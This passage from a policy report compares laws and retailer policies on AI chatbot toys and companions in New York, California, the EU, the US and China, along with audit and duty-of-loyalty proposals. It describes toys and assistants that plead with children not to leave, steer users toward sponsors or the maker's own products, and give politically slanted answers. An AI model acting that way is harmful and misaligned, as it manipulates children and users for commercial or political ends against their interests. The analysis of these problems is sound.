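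The New York State Senate's original bill would also have required officials to report on the toys' business model, including whether the toys induced users to buy subscriptions, virtual currencies or goods. The March version dropped that report. When the Senate passed the bill, its sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, said that experts would study the toys' effect on children during the pause, and the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* mentioned an interagency task force, so the version that passed may include some kind of study.

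A month earlier, on 28 October, Hochul had signed a broader law on chatbots for under-18s. It bars companies from offering minors chatbots that pretend to be human or build emotional dependency, with penalties of up to $25,000, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026).

An earlier version of that bill, also called *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), was more specific, forbidding flattery and any output framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions or emotional appeals". Under that wording, an AI toy could not have told a child that it would be sad if she left, or claimed to have a favourite film. That version also gave companies 180 days to comply. If the signed law kept that period, it would take effect in late April 2027.

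The Business Council, the state's main employers' group, objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026) that the bill would cover educational and general-purpose tools that help minors every day. The earlier print supports this objection, because it forbade a chatbot to use personal matters it had learned from a minor more than twelve hours before. If a boy told a tutoring program on Monday that he was anxious about fractions, the program could not have used that information on Tuesday.

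### What European, federal and Chinese rules cover

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of an AI toy that rewards children with praise and digital prizes for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. A child's fall from a bookcase would clearly meet the harm requirement, but a toy that only gets a child to ask for a second *Frozen* doll would not meet it.

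EU consumer law has no such threshold. The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids companies to hide the commercial purpose of what they tell consumers if this could affect a decision to buy. It bans some practices outright, including paid promotion disguised as editorial content, search results that conceal payment for a higher rank, and advertisements that directly urge children to buy something or to persuade their parents to buy it. A toy that said "ask Mummy for the Barbie video" in order to sell a subscription would probably break the last rule, but a toy that only said it loved Barbie would not, because it wouldn't be urging the child to buy or ask for anything.

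The EU's new Toy Safety Regulation became law at the start of 2026, but most of it does not apply until August 2030. It will require manufacturers to consider, where appropriate, the risks that digital toys pose to children's mental health. This requirement could cover a robot that makes a child anxious about leaving it, but it is unlikely to cover one that makes her fond of a film.

In the United States, the FTC can act against deceptive practices, which are statements or omissions likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to a purchase. When a company aims a practice at children, the FTC asks how a reasonable child would understand it, which helps in a case like Cayla's. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion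 to settle FTC claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. But that case concerned screens and buttons, and no court has decided whether a robot's plea to a child is an unfair practice.

The FTC would also have difficulty writing a general rule. In 1980, after a fight over television advertisements for sugary food, Congress restricted the agency's power to issue rules against children's advertising on the ground that it is unfair. The agency can still bring cases against individual companies.

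China has gone furthest on emotional manipulation. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users. The draft banned both emotional manipulation that harms users' mental health and "emotional traps" that lead them into unreasonable decisions. It barred providers from making psychological control or dependence a design goal. It also required them to offer an easy way out of emotional companionship services and to stop promptly when a user asked to leave. The final rules appear to have taken effect in July 2026.

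The same draft forbade content that endangers national security or harms the nation's honour, and required providers to train on data consistent with core socialist values, as China's 2023 rules on generative AI also do. The Chinese government is therefore protecting users from companies' influence while keeping its own. Under the draft, a toy bear would have to let a child end a conversation when she said goodbye, but it could not give her a balanced account of Taiwan.

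### Which rule would have reached which case

The table shows how these rules apply to four kinds of influence, assuming the user lives where each law is in force. The entries for New York and China are based on the earlier published texts of those rules.

| Rule | Applied in December 2026? | Scripted doll that praises films | Toy's plea not to leave | Toy's political answer | Adult's assistant that favours a sponsor |
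|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 867 | No, from January 2027 | Probably not | Yes, by banning the toy | Yes, by banning the toy | No |
| New York's law on chatbots for minors | No, probably from April 2027 | No, it covers only generative AI | Yes | Only if framed as the toy's opinion | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Yes | No, too little harm | Only with significant harm | Very unlikely | Only with significant harm |
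| EU consumer law | Yes | Yes, with proof of a commercial purpose | Perhaps, if it affects a purchase | No | Yes, if the payment is hidden |
| EU Toy Safety Regulation | No, from August 2030 | Unlikely | Perhaps, as a risk to mental health | Unlikely | No |
| US law on unfair and deceptive practices | Yes | Yes, with proof of a hidden commercial tie | Perhaps, but untested | No | Yes, if the payment is hidden |
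| China's rules on human-like AI | Apparently | No | Yes | No, they require official views | Perhaps |

Existing law covers hidden payment better than it covers the other problems, and it applies even when the user is an adult. But regulators have to find the payment first, and a company that discloses it has mostly met its legal duty, even though a warning and "Sponsored" labels made little difference to what people chose in Salvi's experiment. The rules are also poorly suited to companies that promote their own goods. Nobody paid Mattel to have Hello Barbie talk about Barbie's pets, so a European regulator could not have relied on the ban on paid promotion disguised as editorial content. It would have had to argue that Mattel was hiding its commercial purpose, which would have been hard because the doll was sold in a box labeled "Barbie".

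A second gap is that only the Chinese rules clearly protect adults whose companion apps beg them to stay. American and European regulators would have to stretch laws meant for misleading claims or harassment by salespeople.

Outside China, almost no law addresses political influence by these products. SB 867 would have kept Miiloo off Californian shelves, but only by banning all chatbot toys, and it does not apply to Grok. There is a good reason for this gap, since a government that could forbid slanted answers about Taiwan could also decide which answers count as slanted. Requiring companies to disclose political instructions would be safer than judging the answers, though it would miss political slant that comes from a model's training.

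### Rules aimed at divided loyalty itself

The most direct proposal is a legal duty of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes a client. The law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog set out a version in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). Their duty would require companies that people trust with their data and online experiences to act in those people's best interests, and would bar the companies from designing products that conflict with those interests. In the u + λr formula, the law would set λ at zero. The company could still charge for the assistant, but when a user asked for a kettle, the assistant would have to recommend the best one for her.

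Lina Khan and David Pozen raised the main objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), responding to an earlier proposal of this kind. A company's directors already owe a duty to its shareholders. If the company earns its money from advertising, that duty conflicts every day with the duty to users, and Khan and Pozen expected users to lose. A legislature can partly address this by stating that the duty to users comes first. It is harder to say what loyalty requires when the parent who bought the toy and the child who talks to it want different things. A user who cannot tell that her assistant is disloyal will not sue the company, so auditors would need to check that it fulfills its duty.

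A narrower rule would separate companionship from selling. Since the 1970s, the US Federal Communications Commission's policy against "host selling" has barred characters in children's television programmes from advertising products during or right beside those programmes, because young children trust the characters and do not easily tell the story from the advertising. A similar rule could forbid any toy or companion device that presents itself as a friend from recommending products for money or promoting its maker's own products. It would have covered Miko 3's suggestions to open Disney Stories, without anyone having to measure harm.

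The objection is that without advertising, some families could not afford a companion, and makers would depend more on subscriptions, which give them a reason to make a child reluctant to part with the toy. This objection is weak for children's toys, because subscriptions already bring in most of the visible income. It is stronger for adults' assistants, because hundreds of millions of people use the free versions.

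Xinhua reports that a California law signed in September requires chatbot developers to publish yearly assessments of the risks to children and submit their products to independent audits. Newsom also signed two bills that set standards for outside audits of AI systems, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

Audits suit this problem because questioning a device is much easier than studying its users. Suppose an assistant choosing between two evenly matched products names the sponsor's 55 per cent of the time instead of 50. An auditor would need about 780 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, and a computer could ask them in an afternoon. Detecting a shift of the same size in which films children choose would take more than 3,000 children.

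Audits can miss problems that auditors don't look for. An auditor assessing risks to children may test a toy for sexual content and self-harm but never ask it about brands. The auditor also needs a list of the company's sponsors to recognize answers that favor them. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can pick one that asks easy questions, and it can change the system prompt the day after the audit ends. Unannounced tests on devices bought from ordinary shops would solve some of these problems.

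Finally, the owner of a device could control its software. FoloToy already publishes instructions for owners who want to run a toy's server themselves. An owner who does this can read every instruction the toy follows, choose the model, refuse updates and keep advertisers out. The main objection is that very few parents have the skill or the time, and those who try may remove safety filters by mistake. Running the server also would not remove opinions that a developer has trained into the model. A parent who runs the toy also becomes its controller, with goals that a child, and especially a teenager, may not share. Ready-made software from a trusted school or charity would make the server easier to run, but the family would then be relying on that organisation's loyalty.

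### The appeal to Amazon and eBay

On 23 November 2026, more than 155 groups and experts from six continents wrote to the heads of Amazon and eBay. The coalition included Fairplay, the British group Alliance 4 Children and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's Anxious Generation Movement. It had found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site and, in late October, nearly 30 on its British one. Most came from little-known outside sellers, and several were advertised as able to clone family members' voices or track a child's "emotional growth".

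According to Verghese, the coalition made four demands:

- suspend sales of any toy with a generative chatbot if sellers market it to under-16s or under-16s will probably use it
- keep them off sale until independent tests show that they are safe, including for children's psychological development
- stop listings that market chatbots to children as friends or emotional companions, and correct contradictory age labels
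- warn existing customers and offer refunds

Only the third demand addresses how these toys gain a child's trust. None of the four mentions advertising or who decides what a toy says, although the coalition pointed out that a company can change a toy's AI remotely at any time.

Amazon first said it had removed the products the coalition named while it reviewed the claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026), which summarizes the *Guardian*'s report. Amazon had earlier taken down a plush bunny that gave Alliance 4 Children's testers a sexual answer, but the same toy came back within 48 hours under another seller's name, and Amazon had to remove it again.

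*Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of "Chucky"-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that by 2 December Amazon was removing most AI toys for children, but only in the United States and Canada. Rachel Franz of Fairplay said that Amazon had missed a few toys, and asked it to publish how it will approve toys in future.

eBay went further two days later. Its new policy bans children's toys worldwide if they "connect to a companion AI chatbot", a spokesperson said, according to Faisal (2026), in *eBay Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Children Worldwide*. Fairplay welcomed the decision in Verghese (2026), in *Breaking News*, and called on Amazon to extend its own removals to the rest of the world. The words "connect to" also settle a question that SB 867 leaves to the courts, which is whether a toy "includes" a chatbot that runs on a distant server.

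The two companies' statements to the press do not mention refunds or warnings to families who already own a toy. Walmart, which the coalition had not addressed, told Giella that it blocks AI and internet-connected toys for children unless they meet its certification requirements.

The retailers acted before either state's ban took effect, and eBay's policy also applies in countries that have no such law. But a company can reverse its policy without a vote. As a condition of sale, Amazon could require each toymaker to hand over the toy's system prompt, the name of its AI model and a list of any brands that pay for a mention, which SB 867 does not require. Amazon has announced no such requirement, and AI companions for adults remained on its site.
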